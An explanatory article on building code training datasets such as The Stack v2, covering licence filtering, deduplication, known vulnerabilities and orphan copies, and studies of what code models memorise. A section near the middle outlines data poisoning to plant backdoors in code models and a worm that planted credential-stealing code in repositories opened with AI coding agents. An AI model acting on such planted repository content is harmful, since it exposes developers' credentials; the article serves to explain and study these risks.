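# Training large language models on open-source code: vulnerable code, poisoned repositories and licences

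## How public code becomes training data

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Those that can write software learned to do so mostly from public source code, the human-readable text of programs, which people post on sites such as GitHub, the largest host of software projects. Much of this code is open source, meaning its authors let others read, change and reuse it under the terms of a licence. The quality varies enormously, from well-tested libraries to student exercises, abandoned experiments, files in which somebody left a password and, occasionally, malware. Whoever trains a model has to collect this code, decide what they may use and what is worth using, and turn what remains into a dataset.

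A flawed file in such a dataset does not prove that a model will reproduce the flaw, and flawed code from a model harms nobody until someone runs it. Claims about flaws in the data, flaws in the model's output and actual harm each need their own evidence, and that evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Repositories, vulnerabilities and licences

A repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. Most projects use git, a version-control system that stores each change as a commit. A commit records the author, the time, a short message, the state of the project's files after the change and a reference to the previous commit. Comparing a commit with the previous one shows which file versions the change replaced. One exact version of a file is called a blob, and git identifies it by a hash, a 40-digit code computed from its content. Changing a single character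 creates a new blob, but every unchanged copy of a file is the same blob, even across a thousand repositories, so researchers can follow a file from project to project without reading it. A project's maintainers look after it and decide what goes into it.

Two public catalogues, CVE and CWE, describe security flaws. Each CVE entry describes a known vulnerability in particular software. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in the logging library Log4j. Each CWE entry describes a type of weakness that any program might have. CWE-89 covers programs that paste a user's input into a database command, and CWE-798 covers passwords and keys written into the code itself. Maintainers who fix a vulnerability often include its CVE number in the commit message.

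Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any reuse, usually on condition that the author and the licence are named. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a derivative work to put it under the same licence. Much public code has no licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) notes that such code defaults to "all rights reserved", although readers often assume they are free to use it.

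Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and code from a huge corpus. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a small-scale example of staged training for Pharo, a little-used programming language. One dataset taught the models Pharo's syntax and main features, and a second adapted them to the way programmers ask for completions.

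### The Stack v2, step by step

The Stack v2, a public dataset of code, is the best-documented example of how repositories become training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode, an open research collaboration stewarded by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built it to train the StarCoder2 family of models. Other teams prepare code in much the same way; *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists licence screening, removal of generated or sensitive content and near-deduplication among the usual steps. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted 582,933,549 unique blobs in the full version of The Stack v2 and 87,175,702 in the smallest filtered version, which is limited to 17 programming languages. The smaller version should be a subset of the full one, but they found an overlap of only 26%, so a rate measured in one version can't be applied to the other.

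BigCode took the code for The Stack v2 from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically copies public repositories. From the archive as it stood on 6 September 2023, the team extracted the most recent copy of every GitHub repository, keeping only the last commit on the main branch, the project's principal line of development. If a maintainer fixed a flaw a week after that copy was made, the dataset still has the flawed file. It also includes outdated copies of library files in other repositories, even where the library itself fixed the file years ago. The dataset omits the earlier and later commits that would reveal these repairs. World of Code, a research collection that covers the version histories of nearly all public projects, holds over 26 billion blobs (versions of files), almost 45 times as many as the full Stack v2. Jahanshahi and Mockus used it to check the dataset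 and found that even the smallest version contained 19,944 blobs for which a later commit fixed a known vulnerability (CVE).

Planted content can also enter during collection. Anyone can open a GitHub account and publish a repository, and a collector that takes in all of GitHub will include it.

BigCode next filtered the files by licence. It had no project-level licence information for 96.93% of the repositories, so it looked for files that might contain or mention a licence, such as a LICENSE file or a README, ran a detection program called ScanCode on them, and applied whatever it found to all files under the same directory path. It then excluded files with copyleft or commercial licences and kept those with permissive licences or no detected licence. The first version of The Stack had left out files with no detected licence. BigCode excluded copyleft code because it was unsure how its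 authors felt about model training and because there was relatively little of it.

This method can mislabel a file because it assigns the licence according to where the file sits. If a programmer copies a GPL file into a project with an MIT licence at its root, and the GPL notice is lost, ScanCode reads the MIT licence correctly but the file still gets the wrong label in the dataset. Keeping unlicensed files, by contrast, is a choice, and other teams have chosen differently. The Pharo researchers accepted only MIT-licensed repositories, reasoning that a missing licence grants no right of reuse, and *DeNovoSWE* (2026) also excludes repositories whose licences are missing or unknown.

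Authors could also withdraw their code. BigCode announced the training run in advance, offered a search tool called "Am I in The Stack", and accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023. It removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, containing 22,066 source code files. BigCode's web page for the dataset, *The Stack v2*, lists a later release that excludes repositories whose owners opted out before 9 April 2024, but BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on an earlier release.

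Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical files, needs a measure of likeness. BigCode cut each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (roughly, words and symbols) and compared the sets of runs by their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that two files share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take too long, so BigCode used MinHash, which shrinks each set to a short signature from which a program can estimate J. An index then groups files with similar signatures, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. BigCode kept one file from each group, preferring repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks) and more forks (copies of a repository under another account). If there was a tie, it chose the repository with the latest commit.

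Deduplication can discard the repaired version of a vulnerable file and keep the vulnerable one. Suppose a file has 1,000 distinct runs and a repair changes one token in the middle. The change affects at most five runs, so the old and new versions share 995 out of 1,005, J is 0.99, and the method treats them as duplicates. Which version survives depends first on the popularity of the repositories they came from, and a popular repository can hold an old copy. A bug also made BigCode's deduplication program discard more files than the team intended, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

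The quality filters check a file's form. They drop files that have more than 100,000 lines, have very long lines, or contain fewer than a quarter letters by character count, as well as files that were generated by another program or consist largely of encoded data, with exceptions for some formats. Fifteen volunteers also looked through samples of about 1,000 file types and rejected 130. *MidTool* (2026) adapts the line-length and letter-count tests. These rules remove a lot of junk, but they don't test whether a program works or is safe, so a neatly formatted function with an injection flaw passes all of them. Some teams also use popularity as a proxy for quality. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, requires at least ten stars for the repositories its team collected. Jahanshahi and Mockus are sceptical of this and cite earlier BigCode work in which selecting by stars did not help.

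A model called StarPII searched the source code for names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses and masked those it found. Any it missed stayed in the text. The antivirus program ClamAV then removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of those it scanned. That figure counts matches with known malware. It doesn't measure how common ordinary vulnerabilities were, because ClamAV wasn't looking for them.

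What was left went into training. For a sequence of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for correctness. A vulnerable line lowers the loss, when the model predicts it well, exactly as a sound line does. The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, went through 4.1 trillion tokens drawn from 913 billion unique ones, or about four and a half passes over the data, so it met a typical flawed file several times. Half the time BigCode put the repository's name and the file paths in front of the code. The format had no field for the licence, the author or the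 commit.

### Code data since 2024

In July 2026 Hugging Face released a successor, *The Stack v3*. It covers 224 million repositories, which the company copied directly from GitHub up to 7 August 2025, and its training version has about 4.9 trillion tokens. It largely follows the earlier dataset's method, with the same kind of licence detection and the same decision to keep unlicensed files, but deduplication now works across programming languages and checks each proposed match. Hugging Face warns that licence labels can be wrong, that the data may include malicious code, and that keys and email addresses may have survived the masking. The raw version is not masked.

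NVIDIA has also published code datasets, called Nemotron, which other groups train on. *daVinci-LLM* describes the human-written part of the first release as permissively licensed code from GitHub, with about 220 billion tokens left after exact and near deduplication and further quality filtering. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from NVIDIA's repositories and drops every one that contains a server-side secret, such as a cloud key, whereas BigCode masked the secret and kept the file. It also discards code in Python 2, an obsolete version of the language.

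The Nemotron sets also include text that a model generated from the human-written code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists reviews, questions and answers, rewritten versions, step-by-step explanations and translations into other programming languages. The generated code may repair a flaw in the original or carry it into another language. A search for the original blob will not find the translated flaw, because the new file has a different hash.

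Lozhkov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the makers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose how they had developed them, and that several companies that released their models' weights did not release the training data. In 2026, Hugging Face still says that most code models are trained on data that outsiders never see. A flaw found in The Stack v2 is therefore direct evidence about StarCoder2 and other models trained on that dataset, but only indirect evidence about a closed commercial model. The developer of a closed model probably used much of the same public code, but may have cleaned it better or worse.

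### A fourth kind of software supply chain

A software supply chain is the set of routes by which code, or knowledge about code, gets from one project to another. Mockus distinguished three such routes, and Jahanshahi and Mockus later argued that language models add a fourth.

When a project depends on a library, such as one that reads dates, it fetches and runs the library's code under the library's name. If one of the library's functions has a flaw, the project inherits it, but it also gets the repair when it updates, and security tools can list the dependency and warn about it. The risks are that the library's maintainers may neglect it or change it so abruptly that other people's programs break.

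When a programmer copies the file into another project, the copy receives no updates from the original, so the flaw stays until somebody in the new project notices it. A developer who learned the faulty technique in one place may also write it afresh in another, without copying any code.

A model trained on the library's code can also reproduce the faulty function in someone else's program. Jahanshahi and Mockus compare this to copying code along with its flaws, except that the process hides where the code came from. Someone who copies a file by hand knows where they found it, and an unchanged file keeps its hash. Generated code usually can't be traced in either way, because the user has never seen the library and the variable names may differ. If the library is later repaired, the fix reaches neither the model nor the program. People also publish code written by models, which may then be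 collected for later training datasets, as *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes of a dataset gathered in 2025.

The comparison gives clearer evidence about where code came from than about its flaws. Models do not copy everything they have seen, and they can combine what they learned into code that appears nowhere in the training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that vulnerabilities in a dataset affect the code a model writes.

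### Attacks through training and attacks at use

Most flaws in training data are accidental, but some can be introduced deliberately. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in public code in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

News reports often use similar headlines for a different attack, which targets coding agents. These are models that read files, run commands and edit code on a programmer's computer. The attacker puts malicious instructions or programs in a repository and waits for somebody to open it with an agent. Constantin (2026) reported in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub disabled the 73 repositories in June 2026 after the worm, a program that spreads by itself,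 planted malicious code in them. The code stole developers' login credentials when they opened an affected project in AI tools such as Claude Code or Cursor.

An attack that takes place when someone uses a model on a malicious repository does not change the model, and taking the repository offline protects everyone who has not yet opened it. Poisoning training data is slower and less certain, because the poisoned code must first get through collection and filtering. If it succeeds, deleting the repository does not change the models already trained on it, and people who receive suggestions from those models may never have heard of the repository.

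## Known vulnerabilities in public code datasets

Most of the vulnerable code in public datasets got there by accident. A programmer made a mistake, someone later fixed it, and the dataset's collectors picked up a copy from before the fix. Git records both the flaw and the fix, so researchers can find many of these files without analysing the code. Jahanshahi and Mockus did this for The Stack v2 in January 2025. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, cites their audit as its source on known vulnerabilities in a training corpus.

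### Tracing a file through its history

The Stack v2 lists the git hash of every file in it, and World of Code, a collection of nearly all public version histories, uses the same hashes. Jahanshahi and Mockus used these hashes to look up the commits that created each file in the dataset and any commits that later replaced it with a new version. If the message of a replacing commit contained "fix", "bug", "patch", "error" or a similar word, they counted the old version as buggy. If the message also named a CVE, they counted the old version as vulnerable.

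Suppose the dataset contains version A of an image-reading file, which BigCode took from somebody's photo app. The file originally came from an image library, where a commit replaced A with B and named a CVE in its message. The photo app's own history has no such commit, but A has the same hash in both places, so the method marks the app's copy as vulnerable. (The same histories traced about 286,000 blobs in the smallest version of the dataset to projects with restrictive licences.)

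Most of the percentages come from random samples of 1 in 128 blobs or commits. About 2.5% of the sampled blobs did not match any commit in World of Code.

| | Full dataset | Smallest version |
|---|---|---|
| Unique blobs | 582,933,549 | 87,175,702 |
| Blobs with a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% |
| Share of updated blobs that a fix changed | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| Share of those blobs whose fix names a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% |
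| Blobs that nobody changed after creating them | 58% | 53% |

In the full dataset, about 101 million blobs had a newer version, and for about 17 million of them the newer version came from an apparent bug fix. The median date of the updates was June 2020, more than three years before BigCode copied the archive, so the timing of the copy doesn't explain the outdated blobs.

Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the entire smallest version, which covers 17 languages, and found 19,944 vulnerable blobs. They traced these to 11,907 commits that together referenced 6,947 different CVEs. Only about one blob in 4,400 is affected, but BigCode trained the two smaller StarCoder2 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on this version, including the vulnerable files.

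Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone used the blobs that were never changed, since the first version of heavily used code is rarely free of errors, but they have no direct evidence. A short, simple file may also never need a change. The method can only find a flaw in a file that has a later version. All 19,944 vulnerable blobs therefore come from the updated tenth of the dataset's smallest version, and the count doesn't cover flaws in the rest.

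### Checking the sample against the full count

The percentages for the smallest version predict how many vulnerable blobs the full search should have found:

87,175,702 × 0.1018 × 0.1436 × 0.0188 ≈ 24,000

This is about 20% more than the 19,944 the search found. The two figures agree fairly well, considering that the last percentage is based on only 83 sampled commits.

Part of the gap may come from the way the sample was drawn. The shares of fixes and CVEs come from a sample of one commit in 128. Commit counts scale up as expected, since 83 × 128 is about 10,600 and the full search found 11,907. But the 83 commits changed 756 blobs, and 756 × 128 is about 96,800, nearly five times the true number. Commits in many repositories can replace the same blob, so a sample of one commit in 128 includes far more than one in 128 of the changed blobs. For the full dataset, the same multiplication gives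 649 million updated blobs, which is more than the dataset contains. Multiplying by 128 therefore works only for the commits, although Jahanshahi and Mockus write that readers can do it for all these counts.

The percentages are more reliable than the scaled-up blob counts, though they give extra weight to files that many projects have copied. Scaling up to the full dataset gives about 410,000 blobs with a later CVE fix, but this is a rough projection because the complete search covered only the smallest version.

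### Orphan vulnerabilities

Even the latest commits that BigCode collected contain old flaws, because fixes to the original code do not automatically reach copied files. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) uses the term "orphan vulnerability" for a flaw that persists in copied code after another project has found and fixed it. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PointCloudLibrary, which contained code from the compression library zlib but lacked zlib's patch for CVE-2016-9840 for nearly nine years. Anyone who collected the project's latest commit during that time also collected the flaw.

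The developers of libpng, a library for reading PNG images, fixed a critical vulnerability, CVE-2017-12652, in August 2017. More than three years later, Reid and colleagues found 63,441 projects whose latest version still contained an unfixed copy of the affected file, and only 458 that had moved to a repaired version. Excluding dormant projects, forks and other duplicates left 1,457, of which the researchers inspected 88 by hand. Six had deleted or repaired the file since World of Code last copied them, and 82 still had the flaw. The researchers offered all 82 a patch and waited up to two weeks for a reply. Seven accepted it, one updated libpng instead, two chose to keep the vulnerable code, and the rest did not answer.

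Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning about vulnerable libraries, had not reported the flaw in any of these projects because it reads a project's list of declared libraries, which doesn't include copied files.

Publicity seems to help repairs spread. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, made headlines around the world, and Reid and colleagues found 3,156 projects with a repaired version of the affected file and only 121 with a vulnerable one. Nearly all of the 121 had been inactive since before the repair.

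*Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain* (Reid, Rahkema and Walden, 2023) started with 3,615 vulnerable files and found that programmers had copied 3,014 of them, producing about 3.04 million copies in some 719,000 projects. In 94.4% of cases the copy never changed, in 3.3% the project later replaced it with the repaired version, and in 2.3% it changed in some way that may or may not have removed the flaw. These figures probably include some harmless files, because the study treated every version before the repair as vulnerable, and the earliest versions may predate the flaw.

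He, Mockus and colleagues found 17,314 commits that had copied a file version with a known vulnerability. In 88% of them, the programmer had placed third-party code, such as a library, directly inside the project. Four fifths of the commits with a severity rating scored at least 7 out of 10, which counts as high. Where the researchers observed a later repair, the median delay was 640 days. In a broader sample of copied files, most of them unrelated to security, only 4.3% of the copying events recorded where the files had come from. Without that record, a maintainer may have no way of learning that a repair exists.

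### Why deduplication and star counts leave them in

Exact deduplication keeps both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a file because their hashes differ. Near-deduplication usually keeps only one, but it could be the vulnerable one, since BigCode's program selected mainly by popularity. If one project has edited its copy heavily enough, the two versions fall below the similarity threshold and both remain in the dataset.

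The smallest version has lower shares of outdated and vulnerable blobs than the full dataset, so the processing may have helped. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to deduplication, because the smallest version also covers fewer programming languages and is not a true subset of the full one.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden found that 83.3% of the GitHub projects with orphan vulnerabilities had no stars, so requiring a minimum number of stars would exclude most of them. But it would also exclude sound code from unpopular projects, and the popular projects that remain still contain vulnerable code. Affected projects with at least 100 stars contained 6.28 vulnerable copies on average, compared with 4.23 across all affected projects, possibly because they are bigger and have more files to copy. They were more likely to repair their copies, but half of the flaws they repaired had lasted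 more than three years. When Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus searched for an OpenSSL flaw that its developers had fixed in March 2021, they found vulnerable copies in ten projects with more than a thousand stars, four of which had more than 10,000.

### How reliable the count is

The search for fixes relies on certain words in commit messages. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 randomly chosen commits by hand and found three that were not clearly bug fixes. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. Some of the search words are also very broad. For example, GitHub uses "issue" for any entry in a project's task list, including a request for a new feature.

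A CVE number is stronger evidence, but it applies to the whole commit, and the method counts every file the commit changed. A programmer who fixes a vulnerability may also edit a test or a version number in the same commit. Someone who updates an entire library may list the CVEs that the new release fixes, and the method will then mark every replaced file as vulnerable. The 83 sampled commits changed about nine blobs each, so the method probably counted unrelated files fairly often. Reid, Rahkema and Walden avoided the problem by leaving out vulnerabilities whose fix changed more than one file.

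Other errors make the count too low. Maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without mentioning its CVE number, or before it has one, and many flaws never get a number. Matching by hash also misses altered copies, such as a vulnerable file that a programmer reformatted before adding it to a project. It is hard to tell whether the false matches outnumber the missed flaws, so 19,944 is best read as a count of files with a documented security update, not as a minimum or maximum number of vulnerable files.

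Jahanshahi and Mockus did not report how often the dataset contained both the vulnerable and repaired versions of a file, which could affect what a model learns.

### Other audits

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, looked for both versions using a method that doesn't depend on World of Code. They took 16,899 pairs of Java bugs and their fixes, each confined to a single statement, and searched for them in an index of short text fragments from The Stack v2. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14% and only the bug for 7%. So when the dataset contained a bug, it also contained the fix about two-thirds of the time. But a match may cover only part of a statement, so some pairs that seem to have both versions may have only one.

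These results make the dataset look less one-sided than a count of unrepaired files does, at least for simple bugs, few of which are likely to be security flaws. They also fit the idea that old mistakes spread furthest. The bugs that appeared without their fixes had lasted an average of 14,152 commits before being fixed, compared with 6,169 for all the pairs.

Other researchers have run static analysers, programs that look for flaws in code without running it, on smaller datasets. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, report that the analyser Bandit flagged about 6% of the Python functions in part of the CodeSearchNet dataset. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports that an initial scan of another Python dataset, Py150k, with Bandit and two other analysers produced 42,753 warnings covering 22 CWE types. Of these warnings, 6% concerned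 passwords and keys written into the code, and 43% concerned high-severity weaknesses such as SQL injection.

The analysers' rates are far higher than one blob in 4,400 partly because they include false alarms, which Xia and Alalfi could not remove by hand from so large a dataset. Analysers also flag code that has no CVE number. Bandit, for example, warns about any use of certain risky techniques, such as an outdated encryption method or a web request with no time limit, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. An analyser may well also flag an injection flaw in a student's web form, which will probably never get a CVE number.

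## What code models memorise: code, known bugs and secrets

A flaw in a training dataset can reach a model's output through memorisation, the model's ability to reproduce a specific passage of its training data exactly or almost exactly. A model may also write a flaw because many programmers make the same mistake and it has learned the pattern from all of their code. Removing one file from the dataset can prevent the model from reproducing that file, but does little to stop it from writing a flaw that is common in the rest of the data.

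### Measuring memorisation

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, call a passage k-extractable if it is in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that come before it. Researchers mostly use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so that chance plays no part. If they try N passages s₁, …, s_N with the prompts p₁, …, p_N, the memorisation rate is

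R = (1/N) Σ 1[f(pᵢ) = sᵢ],

where f(pᵢ) is the model's continuation and the bracket counts as 1 if it matches the passage and 0 if it doesn't.

Exact matching misses a copy in which the model has changed a name or a comment. Near-exact matching allows for such changes by using a similarity score such as BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1. The score depends on how many sequences of one to four tokens two texts share. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a near-exact copy if its BLEU score is at least 0.75.

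A match can still be a coincidence, because some code is easy to predict. Researchers can check for this with a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but not have trained on the passage. Let x be the real passage, a the continuation by the model that saw it, b the continuation by the reference model, S the similarity score and τ the threshold. The passage is counterfactually memorised if

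S(x, a) ≥ τ and S(x, b) < τ.

Suppose a researcher tests a model on four passages: part of a licence header, a loop over a list, a line that sets a waiting time to 37.5 seconds, and a function that calculates shipping costs. The model reproduces the first three exactly and the function with one variable renamed, so its exact rate is 75% and its near-exact rate is 100%. The reference model also produces the licence header, which appears in thousands of other files, and the loop, which most programmers would write the same way. It gets the waiting time and the shipping function wrong, so only those two passages are counterfactually memorised, a rate of 50%.

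### Early measurements

In a 2021 study, GitHub found that its coding assistant, Copilot, copied snippets of more than 150 characters from its training data about 1% of the time, as reported in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022). This figure covers suggestions in general and does not show what happens when the prompt is the beginning of a file that the model has already seen.

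Al-Kaswan and colleagues collected Python files that had at least five duplicates on GitHub and took 150-token passages from them. They prompted CodeGen-2B-Mono, an open model for Python, with the first 100 tokens of each passage and kept 1,000 passages for which it produced the last 50 exactly. They then tested a range of models on these passages with a shorter prompt of 50 tokens. The largest, CodeGen-16B-Mono, reproduced 47% of them. That rate is high, but the researchers had chosen passages that were widely duplicated and that a smaller model of the same family could recall, so the rate for all of the training data is probably far lower.

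In the same benchmark, CodeGen-2B-Mono reproduced far fewer passages when the prompts were shorter. It reproduced all 1,000 from 100-token prompts, which was the condition for including them, but only 303 from 50-token prompts. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of prompt length because it leaves out any passages that the model would have reproduced only from the shorter prompt.

Larger models memorise more. The smallest CodeGen-Mono model, with 350 million parameters, reproduced 10% of the passages tested, while the largest, with 16 billion, reproduced 47%, including 93% of those the smallest reproduced. Repeated exposure also increases memorisation. CodeGen-16B-Multi, which is the largest model before its last round of training on Python, reproduced only 30%.

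The rate also depends on the type of passage, as the counts for the smallest and largest CodeGen-Mono models show:

| Type of passage | Passages tried | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code logic | 679 | 6% | 44% |
| Dictionaries and other data | 135 | 38% | 69% |
| Tests | 87 | 2% | 43% |
| Documentation | 86 | 3% | 44% |
| Licence text | 13 | 15% | 54% |

In programming, a dictionary is a list of names with a value for each. A model can often predict the next line of a calculation from the lines before it, but it can only reproduce an arbitrary value by memorising it. Small models seem to use much of their limited capacity for such data. Login details are often stored in dictionaries too.

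Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, let CodeParrot write freely instead of prompting it with chosen passages. CodeParrot is a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters and public training data. Its 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens each contained more than 40,125 different snippets copied exactly from the training code, or about two per output. This count can't be compared with the 47%, because nobody had selected passages beforehand, so there is no number of attempts to divide by. Snippets that were common in the training data were also common in the outputs. CodeParrot produced more copies than its smaller version, and longer outputs contained more of them.

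Many of these copies were harmless. In a sample of 381 snippets, 277 contained documentation, such as licence notices and descriptions of functions, and 239 contained code logic (some had both). A high raw rate may therefore largely reflect licence headers and boilerplate, the standard code that many programs need in almost the same form. Unrelated programs also share a lot of ordinary syntax, which loose matching can count as copying, so Yang and colleagues accepted only exact copies.

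They also looked at InCoder and StarCoder, two models already in practical use. For each model, they ranked the outputs by how likely they were to be memorised and searched GitHub for code from the top 100. They found matches for 81 outputs from InCoder and 75 from StarCoder. These results show that the ranking works and that both models probably memorise code, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

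Removing duplicates from training data has had mixed results in reducing memorisation, even though repetition increases it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a similar test with passages of general text on Pythia, a family of models with ordinary and deduplicated versions. At 6.9 billion parameters, the ordinary version reproduced 73% of the passages and the deduplicated one 72%. One possible reason is that the developers removed only duplicate files, so passages that appeared in many different files stayed in the data. They also trained on the smaller dataset for more passes to make up for its size.

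### Separating memory from skill

Building an ideal reference model would require repeating the entire training without one passage, which is far too expensive. Meeus and colleagues found a cheaper approximation that uses checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, which the developers of some open models publish. For OLMo-3, an open model with 7 and 32 billion parameter versions, they compared checkpoints from before and after a late stage of training, using functions from the code in that stage.

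The tests covered up to 5,000 functions per dataset, in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. Each function was 10 to 50 lines long, and another language model had judged that it contained meaningful logic, not just boilerplate. The prompt gave the function's name, its inputs and some of the code before it, up to 250 tokens in all.

The later checkpoint of the larger model produced near-exact copies of 1.6% of the Python functions from one of the datasets, but the earlier checkpoint already produced 1.2%. Only 0.5% were counterfactually memorised. In a set of 5,000, these percentages are roughly 80, 60 and 25 functions. Less than a third of the later checkpoint's copies can therefore be attributed to the late stage of training. The model could already write the others, either because it had seen similar code before or because the code was predictable. Across all the models and languages, between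 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions were counterfactually memorised in near-exact form.

A model can also reproduce what a function does while writing it differently. To find such cases, Meeus and colleagues had an AI coding agent devise ten inputs for each function, run the original and the model's version on them, and compare the results, including errors and changes to files. They counted the two versions as equivalent if they behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs. In one example, the training data contained a function with fixed values for particular cities. The later checkpoint of OLMo-3 wrote a completely restructured function with the same logic, which matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier checkpoint's version matched on none.

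The larger OLMo-3 model reproduced the behaviour of 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the dataset, in cases where there was no near-exact copy and the earlier checkpoint failed. The range was 0.7% to 2.8% for the smaller model and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The reproduced functions averaged 83 close variants in the training data, similar in meaning but worded differently, compared with about 14 for functions that the model did not reproduce. Ordinary deduplication would leave most of those variants in place.

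Comparing the functions' text gave very different results from running them. Of the functions that behaved like the original, 92% were not near-exact copies, and 67% of the near-exact copies did not behave like the original. Meeus and colleagues did not look for flaws, but their results suggest that a search for copied text could miss a vulnerable function that the model has rewritten, and that a copy it finds may no longer contain the flaw.

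Some of the functions that only the later checkpoint got right may reflect skill rather than memory, because the late stage of training included much more than the tested functions and may have made OLMo-3 better at programming in general. The researchers tried to limit this weakness in the method by leaving out any description of what the function should do.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used a method that needs neither a reference model nor the training data. They made small changes to a task that a human would barely notice and measured how much worse the model became. The idea is that a model that has memorised an answer depends on the exact wording of the question and fails suddenly, while one that has learned the underlying skill gets worse gradually. If mⱼ is the model's average performance after j degrees of change, its sensitivity is the largest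 single drop:

sensitivity = maximum over j of (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁).

They applied this to eight open models and 19 sets of test problems. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on some sets, such as APPS, a set of programming problems that StarCoder's developers had included in its training data. QwenCoder's sensitivity stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Sensitivity was low for two collections of known flaws that other researchers had suspected models of memorising: 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, and less than 0.1 for CVEfixes, a set of vulnerabilities and their repairs. But the test is indirect. A model can also fail suddenly because it never understood the problem well, and a model with a low score may still remember individual bugs.

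### Do models repeat known bugs?

Models can memorise vulnerable code. Yang and colleagues show a function that CodeParrot copied exactly from its training data. The function pastes a user's input into a database command, which allows SQL injection (CWE-89). One example doesn't show how often models memorise vulnerable code.

To test whether models reproduce known bugs, researchers have used lines of code that programmers got wrong and later repaired. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, and Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, used ordinary Java bugs, while Asare and colleagues used vulnerabilities in C and C++. All of these researchers gave a model the code before the faulty line, let it continue, and compared the result with the original mistake and the repair. They tested only places where a programmer had made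 a mistake, so the results do not show how often models make mistakes in general.

| Study | Model | Cases | Exactly the old mistake | Exactly the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse and colleagues | Codex, largest version | 16,899 | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Jesse and colleagues | CodeGen-16B | 16,899 | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 153 | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, older bugs | GPT-4o | 546 | 27.8% | 27.7% |
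| Guo and colleagues, newer bugs | GPT-4o | 1,899 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, older bugs | Gemma-7B | 546 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, newer bugs | Gemma-7B | 1,899 | 5.9% | 7.6% |

Jesse and colleagues studied bugs that a programmer can repair by changing a single statement, such as a call to the wrong function. Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot at the time, repeated the mistake about twice as often as it wrote the repair. In the remaining 60% of cases it wrote something else. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and judged about 90% of them wrong, so more than half of all the completions contained a new error. Bigger CodeGen models did better, with repairs rising by 72% from the smallest model to the largest and repeated mistakes by 16%.

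Verbatim recall does not explain these results very well. Programmers had repaired all of the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected its training data in 2020 or later, when the original projects contained the repaired versions. Old copies could have survived in other projects, as many vulnerable files do, but Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues found neither the buggy nor the repaired version of most of these bugs in The Stack v2. Codex had different training data, but if that data was similar, many of the mistakes Codex repeated were not in it.

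Codex also gave the faulty and repaired lines about the same probability, which suggests that both were typical of the code it had learned from. The bugs it repeated had lasted a median of 265 commits before programmers fixed them, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the repair. This difference could be because natural-looking bugs are hard to notice, or because bugs that survive for a long time are copied more often.

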